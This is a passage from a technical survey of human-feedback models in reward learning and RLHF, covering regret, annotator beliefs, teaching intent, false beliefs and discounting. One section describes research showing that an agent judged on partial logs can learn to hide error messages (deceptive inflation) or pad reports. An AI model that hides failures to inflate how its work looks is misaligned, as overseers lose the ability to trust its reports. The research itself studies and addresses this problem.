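Knox and colleagues asked what unlimited comparisons would reveal if people followed each model exactly. They count the true reward function as *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits the data has the same best policies as the true one.

The regret model passes this test. A clip has a regret of 0 if and only if it contains only best actions. People who follow the regret model prefer such a clip to any worse one more than half the time, so if the data cover every pair, these clips rank highest. Together they contain every best action for every situation, which determines the best policies. The proof uses only which clip in each pair people prefer more often, so it holds whether or not people make errors.

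Partial return can fail even if people never make errors. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, with a loss worth -10. People who compare outcomes without error rank a win above the safe result and the safe result above a loss, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. Their rankings therefore don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, which it is at 11 but not at 9. If people make Boltzmann errors instead, the frequency of their errors reveals the size of each gap in value, but partial return then depends on people making errors in exactly the way the model assumes.

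It can also fail when the agent's actions affect when the task ends. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it changes the walker's reward per step from −1 to +1, so the best policy becomes to keep walking and never reach the goal. If each clip has only one step, the comparisons also carry no information about the discount factor, which can change the best policy too.

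These results assume that people follow the model, and they cover only the environment in which people gave their answers.

### How people judged a delivery van

To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the experiment, a delivery van moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. After some practice drives, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips of the van. The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

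Regret predicted people's answers slightly better than partial return did. The regret model gave the answers people chose a geometric mean probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the start, the partial return and the value of the end, reached 58%. In that model, the value of the end counted almost as much as the partial return, and the value of the start about half as much. So people did look ahead, as regret predicts, but they gave less weight than it predicts to what the van could have achieved from where it began. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

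Knox and colleagues then learned reward functions from these answers and scored the resulting policies on a scale where acting at random gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always scored above 0.9, and the regret model nearly always scored higher. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model passed 0.9 more often.

Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data. On the first 1,437 preferences it scored -12.7, far worse than acting at random, while regret scored 0.999. The extra data included pairs in which a clip ends early, with the reward after the end fixed at 0, so that the answers could show whether a step's reward is negative or positive. When the researchers removed only those pairs, the score fell back to -12.7. **Asking better questions had fixed most of the problem**, without changing what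 the model assumed people were judging.

Regret is also harder to use. Calculating it requires the best policy for every candidate reward function, so the learner has to solve a planning problem repeatedly. Knox and colleagues approximated it with 70 policies computed in advance, for a task with six reward features. In simulations, assuming regret when the simulated people used partial return did worse than assuming partial return when they used regret. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful wherever the system is better at the task than they are.

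### What the annotator expects the agent to do next

Regret compares each action with what a perfect agent could do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead picture the agent they think they are training, which may be clumsy. Their *belief-based* model, leaving out discounting, is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\beta\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} A^{b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^{b}(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)}$$

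where $A^{b}(s,a) = Q^{b}(s,a) - V^{b}(s)$. The value $V^{b}(s)$ is what the person expects the agent to collect if it carries on from $s$ in its own way, and $Q^{b}(s,a)$ is what they expect if it takes action $a$ first. If the person expects perfect behaviour, the formula reduces to the regret model.

Now suppose that falls happen only because the agent misplaces its feet. An annotator who thinks it never slips values the cliff path at 6 and the safe route at 2, and prefers the cliff path 98% of the time. An annotator who expects a slip on one crossing in ten values the cliff path at -4.6 and prefers the safe route 99.9% of the time. Both annotators want the same things and saw the same clips. The preference switches at an expected slip rate p of just under 4%, where 6(1 - p) - 100p = 2.

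Dandekar and colleagues tried to change such expectations to test whether they affect people's answers. One group saw a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 people in each group and used only the answers in which people reported extremely high confidence.

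People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Greater caution about driving in general could also explain the result, but people who saw the crash wrote less favourable comments about the car's own skills, as rated by the language model GPT-4. The study is decent evidence that expectations shift answers, but the researchers did not fit their formula to the answers, so it can't show whether the belief-based model describes people better than regret does.

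If expectations matter, it helps to know which ones an annotator should have. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one whose answers would produce the best trained agent. Suppose an annotator's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ. Then

$$J(\pi_\delta) \geq J(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $J$ is the total discounted reward that the trained policy can expect. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. That is the worst case, in which the agent faces the misjudged situation at every step, and a refined version of the bound weights each error by how often the agent gets there. The proof assumes one-step clips and error-free answers. It also assumes that the policy stores a separate entry for each situation, so that a mistake in one place can't spread to others. In a neural network it can.

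Annotators should ideally judge as if the agent were perfect when they can give unlimited error-free comparisons and the agent can follow the best policy. If the agent is clumsy, this assumption can make it do worse, because an annotator who prefers a path along a cliff teaches the agent to walk there, and it falls off. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, using agents that took some of their actions at random.

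| Share of the agent's actions that are random | Average return if the annotator assumes a perfect agent | Average return if the annotator assumes the true share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | -4.1 | -3.7 |
| 50% | -8.5 | -7.4 |

Knowing the true share of random actions clearly helped only with the clumsiest agent. At 30% the error margins overlap, and at 10% the annotator did better by assuming perfection. The opposite mistake did more harm. When the agent was perfect, an annotator who assumed 30% random actions lowered the return from 7.9 to 1.7. So the simulation supports the warning against assuming that agents are perfect, but gives no reason to assume by default that they are flawed. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators clips of the agent's current behaviour before they answer. They add that the clips must be representative, since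 a flattering selection could be used to steer the answers.

Marklund and Van Roy instead allow the annotator's expectations to be wrong and try to learn them. They score a clip by its partial return plus $V(s_T)$, the person's own estimate of what will follow, and fit both $r$ and $V$ to the person's answers. In chess, $V$ accounts for the advantage of having captured the queen, so $r$ can reward only winning. The system can then discard $V$ and pursue $r$. They prove that with enough data $r$ expresses the person's goals, even if $V$ rests on false beliefs about the environment (discussed in the next section). The proof assumes that people prefer whichever clip they imagine leads to the future they would rather have. It also assumes that they expect no clip to alter the long-run future permanently, which is doubtful if a clip ends in lasting damage.

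Partial return is the special case in which $V$ is 0 everywhere, so the method also works for people who ignore the future. It doesn't work for people who judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment. In a 5-by-5 grid, the method recovered the same goal from two simulated people with very different beliefs, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to do so with reasonable accuracy, which is a lot for 25 squares. Comparing clips that end in the same place is quicker, because $V$ then cancels. Marklund and Van Roy did not test the method on real people.

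### People who answer and people who try to teach

So far, we have treated an answer as a statement of what the person thinks is better. But someone who knows that a system is learning from them may choose an answer for its effect on the system. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people systematically changed their demonstrations when they meant to teach.

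Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person is only trying to get somewhere, so if grass is allowed, they are equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A teacher who knows grass is allowed always takes it, to show the robot that it is. If the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is forbidden and then sees a person take the pavement, it becomes 67% sure if it assumes the person is literal, and certain if it assumes the person is teaching. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person therefore leaves the robot less sure than it should be, and the opposite mistake makes it overconfident.

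Boldness turns out to be the worse error. Let $U(H, R)$ be the result for a person $H$ and a robot $R$ who share the same payoff. Milli and Dragan prove that

$$U(H_{\text{teach}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \;\geq\; U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{lit}}) \;\geq\; U(H_{\text{lit}}, R_{\text{teach}})$$

where $R_{\text{lit}}$ assumes a literal person and $R_{\text{teach}}$ assumes a teacher. The left-hand inequality holds because a teacher adapts to a literal-minded robot and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The right-hand one holds because $R_{\text{lit}}$ is by definition the best robot for a literal person. Wrongly assuming a literal person therefore never does worse than wrongly assuming a teacher. The proof allows people to be irrational in many ways, as long as the attempt to teach doesn't make things worse.

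Milli and Dragan checked this against demonstrations by 60 people from the 2016 work on showing and doing. Each person crossed a grid with tiles in three colours, and stepping on a given colour either was safe or lost them 2 points. Some people earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count too. The robot had to work out which of the eight possible combinations of safe and unsafe colours was the true one. As the proof predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it treated literal people as teachers than when it treated teachers as literal.

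More surprisingly, the robot that assumed a teacher did no better than the literal robot even when people were trying to teach (it did slightly worse, though not significantly). One reason is that many people did not teach as the model expected, and the literal model described 30% of them better. In a simulation with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed a teacher fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

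Improving the model's predictions did not help either. A mixture of literal and teaching behaviour fitted the demonstrations much better, but a robot that used it inferred the colours no more accurately. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how a model can predict behaviour better but infer wants worse. In a set of nine observations, one model makes the behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives the correct wants a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 15% for the other. The first model does worse because of a single ambiguous action, which it treats as equally likely under both possible wants, although in the data the action came from one of them twice as often as from the other.

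### Reward and punishment as messages

The ratings that made it profitable for a virtual dog to walk in circles, described earlier, suggest that people also use reward and punishment to send messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), set out two ways a learner could use such ratings. It could try to collect as much reward as possible, or it could treat each rating as evidence about the policy $\pi$ that the teacher has in mind:

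$$P(\pi \mid f_1, \ldots, f_n) \propto P(\pi)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi)$$

where $f_i$ is the reward or punishment for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. A biscuit then means "that was right", and a learner that reads it this way has no reason to go round again for another. A teacher who expected the dog to chase biscuits would avoid paying for a loop, or would cut the rewards along the path once the dog began to circle.

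Three sets of experiments tested whether people use feedback as a reward or as a message. Participants rated single actions, trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve, and taught learning algorithms that either maximized rewards or interpreted them as messages. In all three, people had a strong bias towards using feedback as a message. *Punishment*, a related study by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, found that people expect a punishment that causes the recipient no loss to work as well as one that does, as long as it communicates something.

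This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's advice to assume a literal person, because their literal person is doing a task of their own while the robot learns by watching. Someone who rates a dog's actions has no task except to teach it, so treating the ratings as rewards to collect isn't a safe default. The ratings are closer to regret, since both compare an action with the right one. But regret is at best 0, whereas people gave right actions a bonus, and those bonuses gave the loop a positive total reward.

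### Single answers from a language model

Some of these distinctions, drawn from work on grids, driving clips and virtual dogs, disappear when people judge chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues note that the regret and partial return models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same situation, both run to the end of the task and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to one prompt seem to meet these conditions. The value of the prompt cancels out and no reward remains to be earned after the answers end, so both models reduce to the difference between the answers' scores. The choice between the models therefore probably makes no difference for the standard comparison in RLHF.

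Whether annotators look ahead does matter when an answer is one turn in a longer conversation, or one step in an agent's work. A clarifying question may be worth little in itself but greatly improve what follows. An annotator who looks ahead will prefer it to a hasty answer, and a system that assumes partial return may conclude that people enjoy being asked questions. The discount factor, which sets how much later turns count, matters again too. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known projects to fine-tune language models used one-step clips, from which one can't tell how much the annotators cared about later turns.

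An annotator's expectations about the agent could affect how they judge even complete answers. Suppose one answer gives the correct dose of a medicine and another tells the user to check the label. An annotator who trusts the agent with doses may prefer the first answer, while one who expects it to get the next dose wrong may prefer the second. This is much like the choice between the cliff path and the safe route. But Dandekar and colleagues tested their model of human feedback only on driving and grids, so applying it to text is a guess.

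The evidence that people use rewards as messages carries over least directly to feedback on AI systems. Ho and colleagues observe that if the task is a single choice, such as pressing a lever once, nobody can tell whether the teacher means a reward as an incentive or as a message. A single rated answer also gives a model no loop of repeated rewards to exploit, but a long conversation might, if the model earned praise at every turn for making progress and never had to finish.

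Milli and Dragan's proof covers comparisons as well as demonstrations, which supports taking annotators' votes literally. But it depends on the teaching being helpful to a literal learner. That may not hold when an annotator rejects the better of two answers because it contains a stock phrase they want the model to drop. The vote doesn't record this reason, so a reward model trained on it may learn to prefer whatever else was in the worse answer.

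## Modelling what the person believes and can see

Someone who answers honestly and literally can still mislead a system if they are wrong about what actions will lead to. The annotators in the last section could misjudge the agent's skill. People also misjudge facts about the world, such as how slippery a path is, and they often judge work they have only partly seen. A system that assumes their beliefs are accurate will attribute all of their feedback to what they want.

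### Mistaking a false belief for a want

Suppose again that the walker fears a 1-in-10 chance of a fall on the cliff path, but the path is safe. The long route looks better to them by 6.6 points, so at β = 0.25 they take it with probability $1/(1 + e^{-0.25 \times 6.6})$, or 84%.

A learner is given many of these walks and the fact that the path is safe. It assumes the walker also knows the path is safe, and estimates the value $s$ of each step to them. On safe ground the short route is worth $10 + 4s$ and the long one $10 + 8s$, so the long route is worth $4s$ more. With β = 0.25, the logarithm of the odds of taking the long route is then $s$. For a rate of 84% that logarithm is 1.65, so the learner infers that each step is worth +1.65, as if the walker enjoyed walking, when each step is actually worth −1 to them.

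The learner can't attribute the behaviour to a fear of falling, because its model assumes that nobody falls on this path, so the penalty for a fall has no effect on its calculation. Because it values each step at +1.65, it would lead the walker down the longer of two paths even in a flat park, and would rate a 20-step detour higher still.

Allowing for false beliefs does not solve the problem on its own. If the walker believes the chance of a fall is $p$, the long route is ahead by $4s + 110p + 4ps$, and the learner must work out two unknowns, $s$ and $p$, from one observed rate.

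| Chance of a fall the walker believes in | Value of a step that gives exactly 84% |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | +1.65 |
| 6% | 0 |
| 10% | -1 |
| 20% | -3.2 |

The walks fit every row equally well. To choose between the rows, the learner needs more information, such as an answer about what the walker believes or observations from a place without a cliff, or it needs to make an assumption.

### A randomised trial of beliefs about slipping

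This misreading can only happen if people's feedback follows their beliefs about the world, which researchers had mostly taken for granted. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption with 211 people. The participants helped to plan routes for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. The researchers computed two sets of reference routes, scoring each step -1, the cookie 10 and a hole -100. One set suited firm ground, and the other suited ground where Elfie had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole when on a tile next to it.

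Each person was randomly assigned to a grassy or an icy setting, and then to one of two texts. One text said that the ground was stable and cliff edges were completely safe, and the other said that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan, so people could not revise their beliefs by watching. After reading the text, they rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the edge.

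They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two plans, correcting a plan by dragging points along it, and stopping a plan partway by placing obstacles that forced a new route. The researchers scored all three by how closely the resulting paths resembled the routes for slippery ground.

Reading the reassuring text lowered the slip rating by 1.33 standard deviations in the grassy setting and 0.92 in the icy one. People who thought a slip less likely also gave feedback that favoured routes nearer the edge. Multiplying the strengths of these two relationships gives the *indirect effect*, the part of the text's influence on feedback that passes through the slip rating. It was 0.59 standard deviations on grass (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55), and the difference between the settings was not significant. There was also no significant difference between comparisons,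 corrections and interventions, so switching to another kind of feedback probably won't remove the problem.

The text shifted feedback by a further 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice that the slip rating doesn't explain. A single rating may capture beliefs poorly, or some people may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the texts described the ground and didn't recommend a route. The split between the explained and unexplained shifts is also less certain than their total, because the researchers randomised the text but not the belief. The total, about one standard deviation in each setting, is good evidence that people with the same goal give different feedback when they are told different things about the world.

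The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less clear. The task was a simple grid, the two texts were drastically different, and the participants were mostly undergraduates and nearly all affiliated with Arizona State University. In practice, people can often watch the system act, which might correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching always helps, since someone who fears a path may never let the agent try it. They did not train a system on the feedback, so the trial doesn't show how much worse such a system would behave.

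### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

One way out is to learn the person's beliefs from tasks where their goal is already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and values action $a$ in situation $s$ at

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

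$R$ is the reward function, and $T$ is the dynamics as the person believes them to be. The usual method puts the real dynamics in place of $T$ and solves for $R$. Reddy and colleagues first solve for $T$ on tasks where $R$ is known, then keep $T$ fixed and infer $R$ on new tasks. In the walker's case, a learner that already knows each step has a reward of $-1$ can pick out the 10% row of the table and use the belief in that row to interpret the walker's other trips along the cliff.

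A single known task is usually not enough to infer what a person believes, because any behaviour on it would fit someone who believes that every action leads straight to the best outcome. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the person's only mistake is to confuse the effect of one action with that of another. They also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same, that the person plans nearly perfectly given those beliefs, and that the system knows the real dynamics.

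In a simulated grid, this method recovered accurate rewards from people with false beliefs, while the usual method failed. Learning rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions made most sense in a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. The software used this slower version to work out where a player was trying to go and chose the action that would get there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game did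 what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The slower version was useful, but it may not match what the players believed, because someone with slow reactions could also play as if the game were slower. The study with people did not test whether the method recovers rewards.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do infer both at once, from ratings. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood floors and so stays out of the living room. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for missing a room, when they would have rated it highly had they known what it could do. Gong and Zhang assume that the owner imagines the best policy $\pi$ for the robot, given what they want and what they believe it can do, and expects a rating of

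$$\hat{f} = f_{\max}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

for a behaviour of $n$ actions, where $f_{\max}$ is the top rating. If the imagined policy would take the robot's two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is 60% of the maximum. The algorithm starts with a prior over rewards and another over beliefs, and adjusts both to explain the ratings.

Gong and Zhang tested it on simulated people who confused the robot's controls, and on real people who misjudged the robot's abilities because of its appearance. It recovered preferences better than methods that assume accurate beliefs, which could infer the opposite of what people wanted. But the designer has to supply the real dynamics, the features that matter to the person, the amount of noise in the ratings and the rating formula. The formula matters a great deal, because if an owner rates only how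 clean the floor is, not how the robot cleaned it, the ratings won't fit the formula and the algorithm may wrongly attribute the mismatch to the owner's beliefs or preferences.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

A person may understand the world perfectly well and still not know what the system did. Someone judging a software agent may see a log of its commands but not the state of the computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that this person follows the Boltzmann rule, scoring each option by an average over what might have happened:

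$$\bar{G}(o) = \sum_{h} B(h \mid o)\, G(h)$$

Here $o$ is what the person sees, $h$ is a full history of events, $G(h)$ is how good that history really is, and $B(h \mid o)$ is the probability the person assigns to $h$ after seeing $o$. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so when each history always produces the same observation, it learns $\bar{G}$, which measures how good the work looks, and trains the system to maximise $\bar{G}$.

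In one example, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure -5, and doing nothing 0. Hiding errors subtracts 1 point whatever happens. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (-6) or never tried (0), so they value that outcome at -3 on average. If the log shows a success, the person assumes that the agent didn't hide errors.

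| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value as it looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | -3 |

The agent learns to hide errors, even though the person suspects this half the time. With these numbers, hiding looks best unless the person is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the log shows nothing after a successful installation unless the agent asks for a long, detailed report, which the person would rather not read. If the person takes the lack of output to mean that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce the report every time.

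Lang and colleagues call these failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. They define both by comparison with the best policy, and neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Under deceptive inflation, the person overestimates the work by more on average than under the best policy, and the work looks better. Under overjustification, the person underestimates the work by less, but the true result is worse.

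They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if training finds a policy that looks best but isn't best, while the best policy doesn't look best. The argument is short. For any policy,

$$\text{how good it looks} = \text{how good it is} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

where each term is an average. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. Either the overestimation has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimation has gone down, which is overjustification. The same reasoning covers DPO.

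The theorem does not establish how often training will end up in this position. It also assumes that the person's beliefs are fixed. If the person knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. Real annotators might grow more suspicious, but only after catching some hidden errors.

If the designer knows $B$, the learner can use the formula above to search for true values that explain the person's choices. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person on four versions of their two examples. Standard learning never found the best policy. Learning that accounted for the person's limited view found it three times, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

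The reason is that the person cannot see some differences. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the person's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learner could assign an enormous reward to success when the agent would have hidden an error, offset it with a low reward for success when it would not, and still explain every choice. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed $B$ causes only a small error in the inferred values.

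### Modelling what the evaluator noticed

Nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer, so $B$ is hard to write down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces it with a list of features that the person cares about. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of the amounts of each feature it actually has, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's score is the same sum, but with the amounts they believe are there.

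Suppose an evaluator scores code on whether it is valid and whether it has a security hole. They give 5 to a valid program in which they see no hole, and -3 to a valid program in which they find one. So validity adds 5 points and a hole subtracts 8. If the first program has a hole that the evaluator missed, a system with that information can calculate that the program's true value is -3 rather than 5.

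Without the second program, the evaluator would never have noticed a hole, so their scores would contain no information about how good or bad holes are. A reward function that favours holes would fit those scores as well as one that penalises them. **The evaluator has to catch each kind of fault sometimes, though not every time**, and the system has to know which faults they missed.

Lang and Forré give the general condition. The scores determine the true values if the true features of every possible piece of work can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists the evaluator believed they saw. This can hold even if many of those beliefs are false. Prior knowledge about what the evaluator could want can make up for some missing cases.

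The result assumes that the designer knows the features, the true amounts and the believed amounts, and that values simply add up. Lang and Forré accept that such exact knowledge is unrealistic, and they prove a version that needs less. Fitting a substitute model to the scores recovers the true values if the substitute can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the correct model allows, and if the scores leave no ambiguity about the values under the substitute. A more flexible substitute is more likely to meet the first condition, but it may leave more ambiguity and so fail the second.

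They suggest building the substitute from a large pretrained model, whose internal activity would supply the features. The believed amounts might come from the same model, instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version that may have blind spots similar to a person's. They rightly call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since the paper contains no experiments and a model can imitate a person's answers without its internal activity reflecting what the person failed to notice.

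### The same work under a different label

An evaluator's beliefs about a piece of work can also depend on who they think produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark a student's exercise. Each teacher saw which of its five answers were right and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, making the suggestion harsh, and 2 for others, making it lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or an AI grader.

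When the suggestion was harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final marks were off by about 1.4 points on average when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 0.5), which makes the error 22% larger. When the suggestion was lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the interval was wide enough to include an effect of similar size in either direction.

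Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how capable and responsible the teachers thought the grader was. The evidence for this explanation is weak because they asked about these views only after the marking, and on average the teachers rated AI graders as less able than colleagues in both conditions. The effect of the label is better supported because the researchers randomised the label, but the task was unusually easy, with the right and wrong answers already marked.

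A feedback model has to treat the label as part of what the evaluator saw. A system that learned from these teachers' marks without recording the label would infer that the same exercise was worth slightly less whenever a harsh suggestion seemed to come from an AI. Designers also cannot assume that people defer to AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information.

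## Modelling limited planning and predictable biases

People who know how the world works and see the whole task can still choose against their own interests, because finding the best option takes time and attention and because they are biased in how they weigh delays, risks and losses. Many of these deviations are regular enough that a designer can include them in the feedback model instead of using β to treat them as noise.

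### Mistakes that save effort

In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon put forward the idea of *bounded rationality*, that whether a decision is rational depends on the limits under which someone makes it. Nobody can compare every possible future. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) summarises Simon's argument, people instead *satisfice*, or look for an option that is good enough.

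*Resource-rational analysis*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, takes the effort of thinking into account. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as decision theory in which the person's utility function includes a penalty for using cognitive resources. Suppose the walker knows the safe route by habit but would have to study a map to find the short one. On safe ground, the short route is worth 4 points more. If studying the map takes effort equivalent to 5 points, the walker does better by not looking, although an observer sees a 4-point mistake. People seem to make this trade-off in practice. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) cites earlier work in which people looking for shortcuts balanced the travel time saved against the effort of planning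 away from a familiar path.

A learner that ignores the effort of thinking will infer that the walker likes long walks. To avoid this, the designer has to specify what the person works out before choosing and where they stop planning.

### Rewards that shrink with delay

With a discount factor γ, a reward $t$ steps away keeps a share $\gamma^t$ of its value. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the share is

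$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + kt}$$

and $k$ measures impatience. This formula produces changes of mind. With $k = 1$, a reward of 5 now beats a reward of 10 in three steps, because the larger one is worth only 10/4 = 2.5. Seen from ten steps earlier, the smaller reward is worth 5/11 = 0.45 and the larger one 10/14 = 0.71, so the person plans to wait. When the time comes, they don't.

A fixed γ can't produce this reversal, because moving both rewards ten steps further away multiplies both values by $\gamma^{10}$ and leaves their order unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other form of discounting has this property.

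Hyperbolic discounting doesn't by itself determine what a person will do, because the person's preferences change as time passes. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym gives a reward of -1, exercising one step later gives -16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth -1 - 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks better than staying at home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth -16 + 15 = -1, and they would rather go home.

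Evans and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning around such a conflict. A *naive* planner assumes that their later self will share their present priorities, so they join the gym and never exercise. A *sophisticated* planner foresees the change of mind and doesn't join. Formally, both value an action $a$ that lies $d$ steps ahead at

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1 + kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

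where $U$ is the undiscounted value, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is what the planner expects to do there. The naive planner predicts $a'$ with the delay still running, at $d + 1$. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, which is how their later self will see it. Both make their actual choices at $d = 0$, using the Boltzmann rule.

The paper's main example is a walk to lunch. Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth takes a longer path to the café that avoids the temptation. The algorithm starts with a prior over the value of each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which are open, their impatience, how noisy their choices are, and their type of planning. It then calculates how probable the observed path is under every combination on a grid of values. Assuming Alice knows what is open,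 the remaining explanations are that she is very erratic, or that she is naive and values the café more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

This changes what the system infers from frequent choices. When someone went to the doughnut shop on two trips and took Beth's detour to the café on a third, the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café (±7 points, a range that includes an even split).

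In another experiment, 120 people had evidence that the walker liked the café and knew which places were open. They rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both paths. Without that background, both the algorithm and another 71 people favoured false beliefs or a plain preference as the explanation, rather than temptation. Agreement with observers shows that the algorithm interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that the interpretation is right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no true preferences. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as a priority for further work.

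Even a correct model of discounting may not be enough to determine what the person wants. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person discounts non-exponentially, their behaviour alone generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy. The gym example makes this plausible, because a sophisticated planner who would benefit from exercise stays at home, and so does someone who would gain nothing from it, but an assistant should encourage only the planner to go.

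Differences between people matter too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers one shared reward function from several experts while fitting a separate, unknown discount factor for each. (A later section gives bounds on the harm from getting someone's short-sightedness wrong.)

### Planners that stop searching early

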